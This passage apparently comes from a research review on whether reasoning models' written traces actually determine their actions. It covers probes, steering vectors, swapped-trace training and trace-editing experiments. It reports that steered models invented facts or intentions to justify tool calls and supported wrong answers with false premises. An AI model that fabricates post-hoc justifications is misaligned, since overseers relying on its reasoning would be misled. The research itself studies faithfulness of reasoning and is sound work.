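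Linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. Their AUROC dipped about 5 per cent of the way into the trace, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

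This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because a probe could be detecting whether any tool fits the request, which is a property of the prompt. The objection is stronger for BFCL because its two kinds of request come from separate collections, which may differ in style.

To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average hidden state before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and used the resulting vector to steer the models. Adding the vector pushes a model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away from doing so. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the action. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

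| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the action. When the tool vector changed it, the model often wrote reasons for the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't, but under steering it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100. Steering induced 62 tool calls from Qwen3-4B on When2Call. Two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of them, and found that the model had invented facts or intentions to support the call in 53 of those 58.

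These results fit the justification account, but the researchers kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote, so it was still pushing towards a tool call when the model chose its action. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an early decision is enough to determine the action.

Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer with its reasoning on, which is odd if the reasoning has no influence on the action. A longer response gives the steering vector more tokens to act on, but the invented reasons may also have helped cause the call. Copying a steered trace into an unsteered run would test whether the text alone is enough to cause it.

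*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for question answering. Probes could predict the model's answer before it began reasoning, and steering along the probe's direction changed that answer. When steering led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes supported it with false premises, and sometimes gave true premises that the answer didn't follow from.

Deciding whether to call a tool is much simpler than choosing a step in a long plan, because there are only two options and the prompt usually contains everything needed to choose between them. The fifth action in a Blocksworld plan, by contrast, depends on the state left by the first four, and the model may not have worked out that state when it starts to write. Even in the tool tasks, the early and late readings disagreed in up to a fifth of cases, so the reasoning may sometimes have changed the decision.

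### Correct plans with invalid traces

If a trace computes the plan, a correct plan should normally come with a correct trace. Researchers can't easily check this for ordinary prose, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to write traces in a formal language. The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze, and the training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* explores the available square with the lowest value of

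*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the number of steps from the start to square *n* and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace lists every square that the algorithm adds to its queue or finishes with. A checking program replayed each trace and marked it invalid if it contained an illegal operation, failed to reach the goal or led to a different plan from the one the model gave.

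Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on data that paired each maze and its correct plan with a trace from a different maze. Some models trained on mazes without loops, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The last column gives results on cave-like mazes, which neither group had trained on.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct plans, same kind of maze | Valid traces among these | Correct plans, caves |
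|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | none | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces couldn't have taken their plans from the trace, because it described another maze. Yet on the loop-free mazes, training with swapped traces worked far better than training with none. This supports the context account, at least for these models. The traces might help by giving the network more tokens in which to process the maze. Or they might help during training, because even a trace for the wrong maze contains information about how squares connect.

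The results for correct traces are harder to interpret because one illegal operation invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens, even if the rest contains the right path. An invalid trace may therefore still have been useful. In a separate experiment, the share of correct plans that had valid traces fell from 88 per cent at the lengths used in training to 52 per cent on the longest problems, but longer traces also give the model more chances to make an error.

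Reinforcement learning widened the gap between plan correctness and trace validity. In the random-wall model trained on correct traces, it raised the share of correct plans from 56 to 89 per cent, but the share of those plans with valid traces fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

These results don't show that the model trained on correct traces ignores them. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data, and training on irrelevant traces favors finding the plan some other way. A model trained on correct traces may depend on the traces it writes, in which case mistakes in them would make its plans worse. This could explain why it did worse than the model trained on swapped traces.

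A follow-up by some of the same researchers found much less benefit from irrelevant traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems that needed up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent.

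| Training traces | All training lengths | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled into one block | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Here, swapped traces were slightly worse than no traces at all. The models needed a useful trace only for long problems. The shuffled traces also never passed the checking program, yet the model did as well with them as with correct traces. The shuffled block still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact, so the traces kept much of their useful content. A trace can therefore fail a formal check and still help the model compute the answer.

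On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces came with invalid traces, compared with 0.5 per cent at 15 operations. About half of these invalid traces looked sound on their own, and the checker found their errors only by comparing them with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues argue that a correct answer and a plausible trace aren't enough to show how the model reached the answer, though they don't conclude that written reasoning is useless.

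### Sentences that change the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) regenerated individual sentences in a trace to test which parts matter to an existing reasoning model. Training on irrelevant traces can't show this. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

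To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, they stopped the trace just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose next sentence, *T*, had a different meaning, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that included *S*:

importance(*S*) = *D*(*p*(answer | *T* instead of *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Both sets of continuations share all the text before *S*, so a decision made earlier in the trace can't explain a difference between them.

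Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that began backtracking, mattered more on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. Its reasoning first headed towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

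Calculations seemed more important when Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately after each sentence. But once the model has chosen a method, it will usually do the calculation that follows, even if the wording of that calculation changes. The answer may therefore depend on a calculation even if the answer could not have changed at that step.

They also found "receiver" heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, especially ones about planning, doubt and checking. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. The attention a sentence receives from these heads depends partly on its position in the trace, so it is less direct evidence of the sentence's influence than the results from regenerating sentences.

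The experiment shows that written sentences can affect the answer, but it covers only 20 traces on problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain. On a problem that the model always solves, few sentences could make much difference.

### Changing a trace and measuring the next action

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) contains the closest test of action selection. In its task, a model had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones, so being unlocked worked like a precondition. Sometimes a background job switched a file's lock and reported which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The model had to work that out from the history. STRIPS has no toggles like this, so the locks are harder to track than STRIPS facts.

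Mouseli and Moayedi stopped two Qwen models before a command and varied the text just before it. The table gives the percentage of move or delete attempts in which the file was locked.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49 | 40 |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 47 | 40 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82 | 40 |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 | 16 |
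| The model's own reasoning | 6 | 4 |

Extra tokens and generic reasoning didn't help, which counts against the context account for this task. A correct list of facts helped less than the model's own reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning also connects those facts to an action. (The percentages rest on only 25 to 128 attempts each.)

They then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and swapped the reasoning traces within each pair. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and never when it was locked. Given the trace written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly. The action followed the trace even when the rest of the prompt showed that the action was illegal.

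When the lock had changed once since the start, swapping the reasoning still changed what Qwen3-8B did but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. In this version of the task, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file even when the file was unlocked and the reasoning was its own, so there were few moves for the swap to transfer.

Editing only the stated fact had far less effect than swapping the whole trace. When the researchers changed "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse in a finished trace, the model changed its decision about moving the file in only one pair. One edited trace read "unlocked (don't touch)", and the model left the file alone. The edits raised the probability of the illegal move about a quarter as much as swapping the whole trace did, which was rarely enough to change the action. But in the state-tracking experiments by Zhang and colleagues, falsifying the last written state nearly always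 produced a wrong next state. In those experiments the model still had to work out the next state from the false one, whereas in the file task it had already written its conclusion.

Other studies also find that models follow a trace's conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that a wrong conclusion inserted into a trace often overrode the evidence in the prompt. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into traces to make models omit something they almost always included in their answers. The share of answers that included it fell from over 99 per cent to below 15 per cent in the Qwen models, and to between 26 and 44 per cent in DeepSeek-R1.

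A model could still form a preference early, write a trace that leads to it and then take its action from the trace's conclusion. The probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues could then succeed even though the action depends on the text. To test whether the conclusion depends on the earlier steps, researchers would need to change a fact before the model reaches the conclusion and let it continue from there. In the three-block problem, they could change "C is clear" to "C isn't clear" after step 3 and see whether the model still stacks A on C.

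### Easy choices and hard ones

Whether a model needs its trace seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B through their traces on multiple-choice questions. It used probes, made the models answer early, and had another language model judge from the text alone whether the trace had reached an answer.

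On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes and early answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, probes, early answers and the text-only judge all started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe improved than the text-only judge. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its hidden states on hard questions too.

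Probes for smaller models needed more of the trace to become accurate. On the recall questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance, while the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately.

A model can therefore decide on an easy tool call early and still rely on its written reasoning in a long plan, and one plan may contain both kinds of choice. In ordinary Blocksworld, a model could decide to unstack C before it writes anything, because C is visibly in the way. In Mystery Blocksworld, QwQ-32B's hidden states for the action words take about 7,000 tokens to stabilize, so the model is unlikely to have a complete plan at the start. Researchers have not yet established which of its later choices depend on the steps it writes.
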